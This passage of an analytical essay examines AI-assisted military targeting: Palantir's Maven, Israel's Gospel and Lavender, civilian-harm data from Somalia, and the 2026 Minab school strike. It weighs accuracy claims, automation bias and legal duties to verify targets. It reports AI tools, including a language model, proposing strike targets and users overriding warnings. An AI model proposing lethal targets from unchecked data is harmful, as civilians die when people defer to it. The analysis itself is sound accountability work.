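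Patriot has the same problem. It shot down two friendly aircraft, but its error rate can't be calculated without knowing how many friendly aircraft it tracked and left alone, and how many missiles a more cautious setting would have let through. Its reputation from the 1991 Gulf War doesn't supply those figures either, and analysts have long disputed how many missiles it stopped there.

Correcting for one disaster can also make the opposite disaster more likely. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the USS *Stark* with missiles, and the Navy then told its commanders in the Gulf that they need not wait to be shot at before firing. Fogarty lists the *Stark* among the reasons Rogers fired.

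## AI fusion platforms in use: Maven and the Israeli systems

The air-defence systems Aegis and Patriot contained expert systems (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform, is used for much more than air defence. It combines almost any data a headquarters holds and helps staff find targets, choose weapons and send orders.

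The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Google, its first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the project. She describes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who drove it, as an intelligence officer infuriated by poor record-keeping on roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. He wanted AI to go straight to the people running operations, bypassing the intelligence staff. That saves time, but it can also remove an analyst who would have questioned a report.

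### From data feed to strike

Maven now takes in more than 179 data feeds, according to Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Vincent reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026) that the feeds carry drone video, satellite images, troop records, and logistics and supply data.

Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Maven's models, trained on millions of labelled images, search video and pictures for military objects. On the screen, yellow boxes mark possible targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces or no-strike zones. A tool called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender then proposes a weapon for each target. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that systems of this type can write the resulting order in the correct format and send it.

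The table applies these steps to the invented case of bulldozers mending a road near a border.

| Step | In the road case | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Drone video, a radio intercept and a shopkeeper's statement enter the database | Staff choose the feeds, and somebody may have to type in the statement |
| Detect | A yellow box appears around each bulldozer | A model, using categories and a threshold that people set |
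| Map | The boxes sit close to a blue outline around a clinic | Whoever maintains the no-strike data |
| Nominate | A bulldozer becomes a proposed target | A targeter, who accepts or rejects it |
| Match | The software suggests a drone or a rocket launcher | An officer, choosing from the suggestions |
| Strike | The order goes out | A commander |

Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, also says that humans will always decide what to shoot and when. Even if that is true of every strike, the commander chooses among options that earlier steps have shaped. If nobody entered the clinic in the no-strike data, the map shows no blue outline, and nothing prompts the commander to ask about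 it.

Maven added language models after object detection, and they allow it to handle much more text. In the spring of 2026, one of them was Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. Defense officials say Maven processes about six million pages a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Officials have said little in public about what the models contribute to a particular target nomination. Summarising ten reports about a building is less risky than proposing the building as a target, but a summary that omits the one report mentioning a clinic could still lead someone to propose it.

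None of these steps establishes why the bulldozers are on the road. The publicly described parts of Maven deal mainly with fusion and targeting, and people still do most of the reasoning about intent. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that a system like Maven could alert a senior commander to unusual enemy behaviour and assess the risks, which would be threat assessment.

### What remains of the expert system

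Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that decision aids like Maven maintain a "knowledge base", a term designers also used in the 1980s. The term now mostly means a continuously updated store of reports, positions and documents rather than rules for interpreting them.

The detectors' categories and the target and no-strike databases still encode some expertise. Users can also design workflows that set which steps happen in sequence and which in parallel. These workflows are sets of rules and, like other rules, can go out of date.

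Unlike the 1983 warning program, the detectors have no rules for a user to read. A Maven user can open the image behind a yellow box and check whether it shows a bulldozer, but can't tell from the model's weights why it drew the box. This matters little when the image is clear, but more when the image is poor or when a recommendation combines dozens of inputs.

The main bottleneck has also changed. MITRE spent years extracting rules from experts, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that the chief obstacle to new uses was access to data, much of which individual units keep in slides and spreadsheets. The Marine Corps has already replaced its manual process for situation reports with a Maven application, which makes the reports available to everyone at once. But a wrong entry can also reach many headquarters, which increases the risk of double counting. The older, separate systems were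 inefficient, but they could produce conflicting reports, which might expose an error.

### Scale and official status

Maven has spread quickly. A 2024 contract was meant to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

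Earlier counts of Maven's users conflict. Palantir's chief technology officer told Congress in 2024 that it had "tens of thousands" of users. Tom's Hardware gives a later figure of 20,000 and says the number had quadrupled since March 2024, which implies about 5,000 users at that time. The officials may have been counting different things, such as accounts and active users.

In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, giving it a stable place in the budget. He also moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's AI office. That office is also one of Maven's strongest promoters, and its head, Cameron Stanley, has called the results "magic on the battlefield". Since 1 October, a new licence has let Marine commands at every level, including the reserves, give Maven accounts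 to authorised personnel. The contract ceiling is nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

NATO acquired a version of Maven in 2025, and Poland agreed in late 2026 to spend about $300 million over five years to equip all its armed forces with it, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. Ukraine uses Maven and other Palantir tools to help intercept Russian attack drones, as Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence* reports. Drone interception gives much better feedback than most uses. A defender usually learns within minutes whether an incoming object was a drone and whether the interceptor hit it, while someone who strikes a building may never learn who was inside.

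### Throughput and accuracy

The best-known claim for Maven is that 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco attribute the comparison to an analysis by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and CSET, where they both work. The corps' first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, had not gone especially well, so the improvement took soldiers and engineers about two years.

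A hundredfold reduction in staff is impressive even if the figure is rough, but Maven can't account for all of it, because computers, communications and satellite coverage also improved between 2003 and 2022. The figure also counts only people in the targeting cell, so it may leave out many who label images, maintain data feeds or repair the software elsewhere.

Other claims describe output, and they count different things:

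| Claim | Reported by | Equivalent per day |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 targets a day before language models, 5,000 with them | GZERO Media, citing Manson | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour | Tom's Hardware, citing a US intelligence official | 24,000 if sustained |
| More than 2,000 targets identified and bombed in Iran in 96 hours | Terrill, citing officials | 500 |
| 13,000 targets struck in Iran in 38 days | Harper, citing Stanley | 342 |

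The apparent conflict between the first two rows may arise because an hourly peak is a poor guide to a normal day and one target may generate several recommendations. The last two rows count attacks. If Maven can process 5,000 targets a day and US forces struck 342, commanders may have rejected most candidates, or the system may never have worked at full capacity. These explanations imply very different levels of human checking. Manson also cautions that AI may not be why US forces could hit so many targets.

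None of these figures measures accuracy. If 90% of the targets a system proposes are correct, it makes 100 mistakes a day when it proposes 1,000 targets and 500 when it proposes 5,000. Keeping it to 100 mistakes a day at the higher rate would require 98% accuracy. The same number of reviewers would also have a fifth of the time for each target.

Faster software could make strikes more accurate if commanders used the time saved for checking. A staff handling the same 1,000 targets could read more of the reports on each, and a search across millions of pages might find the one that mentions a clinic. Accuracy therefore depends partly on how many targets the commander asks for. Speed also matters when a target, such as a missile launcher, will move within the hour.

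The few public accuracy figures are old, and the models have changed since. Manson's book reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. A 2024 Bloomberg article by Manson said that Maven correctly identified tanks about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow, compared with 84% for human analysts in the XVIII Airborne Corps. These percentages also don't separate missed tanks from false detections, the errors that could lead to a wrongful strike.

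### "Accept, accept, accept"

Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but came round to it. He eventually clicked "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little information about why the software had flagged them. Her Bloomberg article quoted a targeting officer who could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour, or one every two minutes, without it.

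This suggests automation bias but doesn't prove it, because there is no count of the wrong proposals he accepted. If almost all the targets were obvious tanks in an exercise, 45 seconds may have been enough. After his click, a commander still had to approve the strike, though each may have relied on the other to catch mistakes.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that commanders "may become too willing to defer to algorithmic recommendations", according to Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*. That warning is a prediction, and Manson's targeter, though an observed case, is only one man. The experiments with Israeli personnel, in which participants trusted a machine less than officers, show that his behaviour isn't inevitable.

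### The 2019 strike in Syria

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. A farm worker named Barakat was riding home with two friends through the Syrian village of Barisha, 300 metres away. Most US surveillance was directed at the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm.

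The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

On this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and a test of vehicle detection would have counted this case as a success. If the men were farm workers going home, the error was in the threat assessment, which people made. Maven still affected the outcome, because without the detection the commander might not have known about the vehicle. Better detection gives commanders more objects to judge, and during a raid they may have only seconds to judge each one.

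### Somalia before and after Maven

The same study tries to measure Maven's effect on civilians over a whole campaign. The news site The Intercept also published it, as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Manson reports that Maven reached a base used by US special forces in Somalia in December 2017, and Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after, using Airwars' records of strikes attributed to US forces. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, from which one can calculate deaths per strike:

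| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | |

Most of the rise in deaths came with the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The rise in the share of harmful strikes is also uncertain, because it is based on roughly nine such strikes before Maven and a little over 30 after, and chance could plausibly produce a difference that size.

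The software may have contributed to the increase in strikes, since finding more targets was one of its purposes. But US policy changed at nearly the same time. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", according to The Intercept (2019). Strikes had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The Nation reports that the change let the military attack anyone it considered a member of the armed group al-Shabab, while previously the person also had to threaten the United States. Fewer agencies had to vet each attack, and officers lower in the chain of command could approve one.

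Each of these changes could have increased both strikes and civilian deaths without any new software. They also began about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strict rules with loose ones. It would be better to compare April to November 2017 with the months that followed. If strikes had already risen by the summer of 2017, Maven could not have started the increase.

Later figures also suggest that policy strongly affects the number of strikes. The United States carried out 219 strikes in Somalia during Trump's first term, 51 under President Biden and 190 after Trump returned to office, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* ("What happened in Jamaame?"), which cites the Guardian. The number fell under Biden even as Maven spread through the US military.

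The casualty data also have limits. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) gave Airwars' estimate as 71 to 139 civilians killed since 2007, while US Africa Command acknowledged two. The new study's minimums for four of those years add up to 104, above the earlier minimum of 71 for the whole period, so Airwars must have added cases, raised its counts or broadened its criteria since 2020. Such revisions are normal for a monitor that keeps investigating, but they would bias the comparison if reporters and investigators paid more attention to strikes after 2017 than to earlier ones.

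Africa Command's figures are lower partly because it accepts responsibility only if a preponderance of the evidence supports the claim. In 2026 it confirmed strikes near Jamaame but said the evidence for 10 to 12 reported deaths there did not meet that standard, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*. The command didn't say whether it had interviewed victims or witnesses. This standard will leave out real deaths when nobody collects the evidence.

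To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would need to know which strikes used it and compare them with similar strikes that did not use it but followed the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses this information, and the study says that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible". Internal reviews of individual strikes could help. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (2023) describes the review of a 2018 strike near El Buur that killed a woman and her four-year-old daughter. The review found that analysts felt pressure to launch the strike as quickly as possible and disagreed about who was in the vehicle. Such pressure could lead to mistakes with or without AI.

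Shabibi's most defensible conclusion is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. This undercuts claims that AI has already made targeting more precise, though it doesn't show that AI made targeting worse. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that the company now stresses this theme more widely. After a strike on an Iranian school in which AI's role was unknown, the AI critic Gary Marcus argued in *Is AI already killing people by accident?* that nobody will really know whether AI is helping or hurting unless the military studies collateral damage empirically.

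### The Gospel and Lavender

Specific claims about the Israeli systems' error rates and review times come mainly from anonymous insiders. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender reportedly scores people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, gave another measure of throughput in 2023, saying that the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that with AI it produced 100 a day during the 2021 war.

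The most detailed account of Lavender appeared in April 2024 in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told their reporter, Yuval Abraham, that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Clues included sharing a messaging group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. Early in the war, Lavender reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

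According to the officers, the military approved wide use of Lavender's lists after checking a random sample of several hundred people and finding that about 90% were correctly identified. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 were not militants. Gaza had about 2.3 million people, so wrongly marking only one civilian in 600 would produce that many errors.

The 90% figure also depends on where the military set the threshold. Lowering the threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them, so the error rate among them should be higher than in the original sample. The figure depends just as much on the definition of a militant. One officer said the training data had included civil defence workers under a loose definition of "Hamas operative". Checkers who used the same definition would have counted such workers as correct identifications.

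The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Suppose ten of every 100 people were marked by mistake, and two of those ten are women. This check would remove the two women but leave the eight men. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take more than 6,000 hours, but would give the reviewer time to check for reported causes of mistakes, such as a phone that had changed hands.

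The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it used no AI system that identified terrorist operatives or tried to predict whether a person was a terrorist. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

The first part of the denial is hard to accept as stated, given a lecture recorded in February 2023 that the Guardian reported on soon afterwards. In it, a data-science chief from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that started with known members of a group, calculated features of the people around them, ranked the results and applied a threshold. He said the military had used it in 2021 to find Hamas commanders, and that people made the final decisions. The lecture supports the claim that Israel used AI to predict membership,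 but it does not cover 20-second reviews or a 10% error rate in the later war.

Later reporting has supported other parts of the insiders' account. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said that its methods remained lawful. Marcus argues that the biggest problem in Gaza may have been the decision to tolerate so many civilian casualties, rather than the algorithms. That tolerance would also have made the algorithms' errors more harmful, because a strike on a wrongly marked man would have endangered his family and neighbours too.

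A strike can be inaccurate even when it targets the right person. In April 2025 the New York Times reported that Israel had used an AI-assisted audio tool to find the approximate location of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. The strike that killed him in October 2023 also killed more than 125 civilians, according to Airwars.

In August 2025, the Guardian, *+972* and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database of more than 47,000 people whom the military considered members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. In May 2025, it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. The military disputed the figures. Because the figures cover deaths from every kind of attack, they can't be used to measure Lavender's accuracy. Investigators would need to compare the people Lavender marked with independent evidence of who they were. The database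 might not provide that evidence, because its entries may come from the same intelligence that was fed into Lavender.

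## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base, and US records apparently still listed it as a military site.

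The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first blamed Iran. But The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk hitting the base beside the school, and no other country in the war uses that missile. The newspaper reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible.

### The death toll

Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died, according to The Times of Israel's *US may have struck Iranian girls’ school after using outdated data*, while the New York Times quoted Iranian officials as saying that at least 175 people had. Reports differ on whether Iranian state media's figure of 168 includes adults. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives 168 children and 14 adults, while Gulf News' *UN-backed experts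 cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives 168 people, most of them children. Gulf News' version may be right, because a November report from Russian state media, Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), cited Iran's Press TV for a total of 168 that included 123 children.

Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A UN fact-finding mission attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two US strikes that day. Gulf News says 22 of those people died in the city of Lamerd, which also leaves 156 for Minab. The two counts may share sources, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

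Outsiders have checked only part of the death toll. Human Rights Watch matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets (*Iran*). In March, an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that only sources linked to the Iranian government had confirmed the numbers (*Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). There is still no final count, but every count that reports children separately includes at least 120 of them.

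### From naval base to recommended target

The building's conversion is visible in public satellite images, but most of what is known about its entry in US databases comes from anonymous sources.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building and the base share one compound | Satellite images |
| By 2016 | A fence separates them, and the building has its own entrance | Satellite images |
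| By 2018 | The yard has a football pitch and play markings | Satellite images |
| 2019 | A US analyst notes the changes in a tool with no link to the target database | Unnamed officials |
| After 2019 | Further reviews of the site lead to no update | News reports cited by senators |
| December 2025 | Dozens of people appear to be playing in the yard | Satellite images |
| Before the strike | Senior officers bypass warnings to recheck old entries | Three unnamed sources |
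| Before the strike | The site enters Maven as an IRGC facility and becomes a recommended target for the first day | Officials in the investigation |
| Before the strike | US Central Command (Centcom) makes coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data | People briefed on the investigation |
| 28 February 2026 | The missiles hit | Images, video and witnesses |

The official records are in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, as The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to the MIDB. The analyst's note therefore never reached the commanders. A letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026) refers to the later reviews that left the entry unchanged.

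Every target in the database has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A source in *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer in March, said that for this site it was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) or Centcom's intelligence staff. The source's uncertainty is a bad sign, although investigators presumably now know who was responsible.

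As war approached, analysts rushed to update thousands of entries. They began with the sites they considered most dangerous to US forces, such as missile positions and aircraft, and left many fixed sites until last because those don't move. *Culisele atacului american*, from the Romanian channel Antena 3, relays this account from a July report by CNN, which cited its own sources. The order made sense for protecting US forces, but it didn't account for changes in how a site was used. If 2% of military buildings were converted each year, about 18% of the entries would be wrong about a building's use after ten years, even if every location were still correct. An attack on a missile launcher's old position will often hit empty ground, while an attack on a converted building hits its current occupants.

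The time of the strike is also uncertain. The provincial governor put it at about 10:45, an hour after the bombing of Iran began. But a father told the Washington Post that he reached the school around 11:20, after a call asking parents to collect their children, and was waiting outside when a missile hit. A photo caption on the Fox News page mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart, which could reconcile these accounts.

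### What Maven is known to have done

In March, officials told the New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI models or other software were to blame. They thought new technology was an unlikely cause and human error a more likely one. In September, officials involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven. These accounts could both be true if the software worked as designed but its users expected more of it than it could do. The September account carries somewhat more weight because it followed months of further investigation.

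The site already had the wrong label when it entered Maven, so Maven didn't mistake a school for a base. Officials say the site then "emerged" as one of the recommended first-day targets. That could mean that the software ranked it highly, that staff did so using the software, or that it passed through as part of a whole list of IRGC naval sites. The Washington Post's sources said Maven suggested targets, supplied coordinates and set priorities during planning for the campaign, but didn't say it did any of this for the school. The New York Times attributes the coordinates to Centcom officers.

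Even less is known about the role of Claude, the language model in Maven. The New York Times says that it helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Nobody has publicly established that the school was one of them, or that Claude summarised, ranked or checked its entry.

According to the Los Angeles Times, some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. If reviewers approved the school as a target because Maven raised no alert, that was automation bias.

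CNN's account seems to conflict with this, because its sources say that MIDB and MARS showed warnings that the data needed rechecking. Perhaps the warnings appeared in those databases but not on the screens that Maven's users saw, or different people saw them. An archived copy of the entry as it appeared in each system would settle the matter.

### The unpublished investigation

Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment, which indicated that US forces had hit the school. Cohen reports that by early July commanders had still not ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official replied that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Centcom, was meant to replace it. An outside investigation has an advantage because the DIA's own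 data was in question, but Cohen's sources say the military could have done both. They also say that Centcom let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, so commanders who were still choosing targets could not learn from it.

Centcom received the investigator's findings in April. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Pentagon officials planned in October to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. There was no sign of its release by late November.

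In findings published in September, the UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. This rules out a stray missile aimed at the base and fits the account of coordinates made from an old entry. But the mission also said the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. A ten-year-old entry can't establish where a commander is today, so if the claim is correct, somebody had a more recent reason for the attack and may have attached a report about the base to the wrong building. The Washington Post's sources gave other versions. One said the building was on the list as a factory, and another knew of an arms depot target nearby. The target's nomination file should contain the reason planners gave. The White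 House and the State Department rejected the mission's findings.

### Old data, haste or command

The old entry might have led to the strike even without AI. In 1999, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had relied on outdated maps and mistaken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The United States had been preparing target lists for Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the Minab site had not already been on one.

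The entry's edit history and the older war plans would test this explanation. If those plans already had the building in the first wave, AI was probably not needed to put it there. If the building had a low priority until staff ran the list through Maven, the software or the way they used it made a difference. The building's presence in the database would prove little, because most sites listed in such databases are never struck.

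Others put more weight on speed and volume. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In past conflicts, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and officials say Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have received updated checks. Haste could explain why nobody caught the error in February, but not why nobody corrected it during years of peacetime reviews.

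Maven's access logs could show who opened the file, for how long, and whether they looked at a recent image. This explanation would be much stronger if nobody checked a recent image and reviewers were clearing dozens of targets an hour. It would be weaker if an analyst had compared the entry with a recent image at a normal pace and still approved it. An audit of the other first-day targets could also show whether errors were more common where reviewers had less time. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told the Senate in May that he knew of only one incident with civilian casualties in more than 13,600 strikes, but the Miami Herald notes that investigations by rights groups and news organisations contradict this.

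The case for a failure of command comes mainly from CNN's three sources. They said that old entries carried a warning and needed a senior officer's approval before going on the target list, and that commanders bypassed the warnings. Two of the sources said the commanders did this to save time. Many outlets repeated the story, but it is still a single report. If it is accurate, the software's warning was right and people overrode it, which is the reverse of automation bias.

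The override log would show who gave the approval, and whether it covered this target or a whole batch. The explanation would be wrong if this entry carried no warning, or if no senior officer saw the warning. If nearly every entry had a warning, the warnings could not have singled out the school, but they would have given commanders a strong reason to wait for the rechecks.

Commanders had also lost, or not used, other chances to catch the mistake. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced Centcom's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site, partly because of a decision to keep the team out of planning, officials told the Los Angeles Times. They could not say whether a review would have raised doubts. It is unclear whether Centcom used target vetting, an optional check on the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official considered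 skipping that check on the first day of a campaign unthinkable.

These explanations could all be true. The old entry is the best supported, because satellite images confirm that it was wrong and several news organisations have separate sources for its use. The bypassed warnings have less support but would matter more for assigning blame. The claim that AI picked out the school has the weakest public evidence.

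### How an old entry comes to look current

A fused display can show a truck that a drone filmed a minute ago beside a building that an analyst classified in 2013, with equally sharp symbols for both. The building's entry has separate dates for when a sensor last observed it, when an analyst judged its use, when somebody last edited the entry and when the platform last copied it. If the screen shows only the latest date, it can display this morning's date next to a judgement made in 2013.

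Fresh evidence of a building's location may also seem to confirm its use. A recent picture of Minab would have shown a building where the database put it. An officer checking the coordinates could reasonably have marked them as correct without asking who used the building. And if the DIA's label appears in the target database, in Maven and on the strike list, officers may count it as more than one piece of evidence.

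### Date stamps, source trails and forced rechecks

A useful date stamp would show the age of the latest evidence about the building's use. At Minab, it might have alerted staff who never saw the database warnings, but probably not the commanders who reportedly bypassed those warnings. A "last reviewed" date could have made things worse, because the reviews after 2019 would have made the entry look more recent.

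A source trail lists the evidence behind a label. Here it should have led back to images taken before the fence was built, and comparing them with a later image would have shown the pitch and the new entrances. The trail would not have included the analyst's note unless it extended to the separate tool. That would require the systems to share target numbers, so that a doubt entered in one marks the entry as disputed in all of them.

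A forced recheck would probably have done the most to prevent the strike. Intelligence officers were already expected to check old DIA data against newer imagery, according to the New York Times, but that expectation alone could not block a strike. Software could change an expired label from "military" to "unknown" and keep the site off the target list until somebody had examined a recent image. If each check took 30 minutes, 1,000 targets would need 500 hours of work, or ten hours each for 50 analysts. That would be difficult in the last days before a war but possible over weeks of planning. The rule would also have to prevent commanders from waiving hundreds of checks at once, for instance by requiring a named officer to give a reason for skipping the check on each target.

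Software can do part of the checking. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing entries with public services such as Google Maps. This school also had its own website. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. No public figures show how many it misses.

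## Who answers for a machine-aided assessment

Military staff may not do what laws and directives require. A former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said in a Sky documentary that internal rules called for rechecking developed targets every three to five years, but that many records went years without review and senior officials found this acceptable. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) write in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that his testimony could matter a great deal in judging the Minab strike if other evidence confirms it.

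### One wrong assessment and eight excuses

Suppose war has broken out near the invented road. Soldiers once took rooms in a village house, and the database lists the house as quarters for an engineer company. The soldiers have since left, and families whose homes flooded have moved in. A listening post then detects an engineer radio somewhere within a few kilometres. The software links the signal to the house and proposes the house as a target, and the commander approves a strike that kills the families.

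| Who | What they could have known | Their duty | A truthful excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | When the soldiers were there; how vague the radio's position was | Report accurately, with dates and doubts | "It was true that day" |
| Database owner | That nobody had rechecked the house | Keep entries current or mark them as expired | "Thousands of entries were waiting" |
| Knowledge engineer or model developer | That the software tends to link a signal to the nearest known unit | Test for such errors and state the limits | "It worked as specified" |
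| Vendor | How customers use and misuse the product | Whatever the contract requires | "The data wasn't ours" |
| Analyst | The age of the report, if she opened it | Check the link and pass on doubts | "The system had matched two sources" |
| Legal adviser | What the file contained, and the answers to her questions | Advise on the law and ask what the label rests on | "The file said it was a barracks" |
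| Commander | What the staff told him, and how long they spent on each target | Take feasible precautions, then decide | "My staff and my lawyer had cleared it" |
| State | All of this, if anyone had joined the records | Organise the work so that checks happen; answer for its forces | "No individual broke a rule" |

The developer's part is easy to overlook, since the developer may have finished work years earlier and never heard of the village. A knowledge engineer, who turns experts' knowledge into rules, may have written a rule that links any engineer radio to the nearest known engineer unit, or a trained model may have learned to do the same. Tests in which the unit had moved out would have exposed the fault.

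### The duty to verify

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target isn't civilian. The United States has not ratified it, but the Pentagon's Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions. The duty clearly covers the commander and probably the staff who build the target list, but it is much harder to apply to a developer who never planned an attack.

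What is feasible depends on the time available, the means of checking and the danger of waiting. A Patriot crew with seconds to act can do very little, while staff who spend weeks planning a campaign can look at a recent image of every building on the target list.

The protocol also requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that a house or school is not in military use. This presumption helps only if someone has a doubt, and an on-screen label such as "engineer quarters" can remove that doubt without adding any evidence.

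Courts judge a commander on the information he had at the time. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway during a retreat. He had expected Soviet troops to pursue him. The judges accepted that he may have been wrong, but judged him on the situation as it honestly appeared to him. Woodcock and Dorsey describe the modern test as what a reasonable commander would have concluded from what he knew and what he should have known.

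Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether a commander can reasonably believe machine output that nobody has verified. Woodcock and Dorsey doubt it, arguing that language models produce statistical inferences rather than checked facts, and that a smooth interface hides where the data came from and how old it is.

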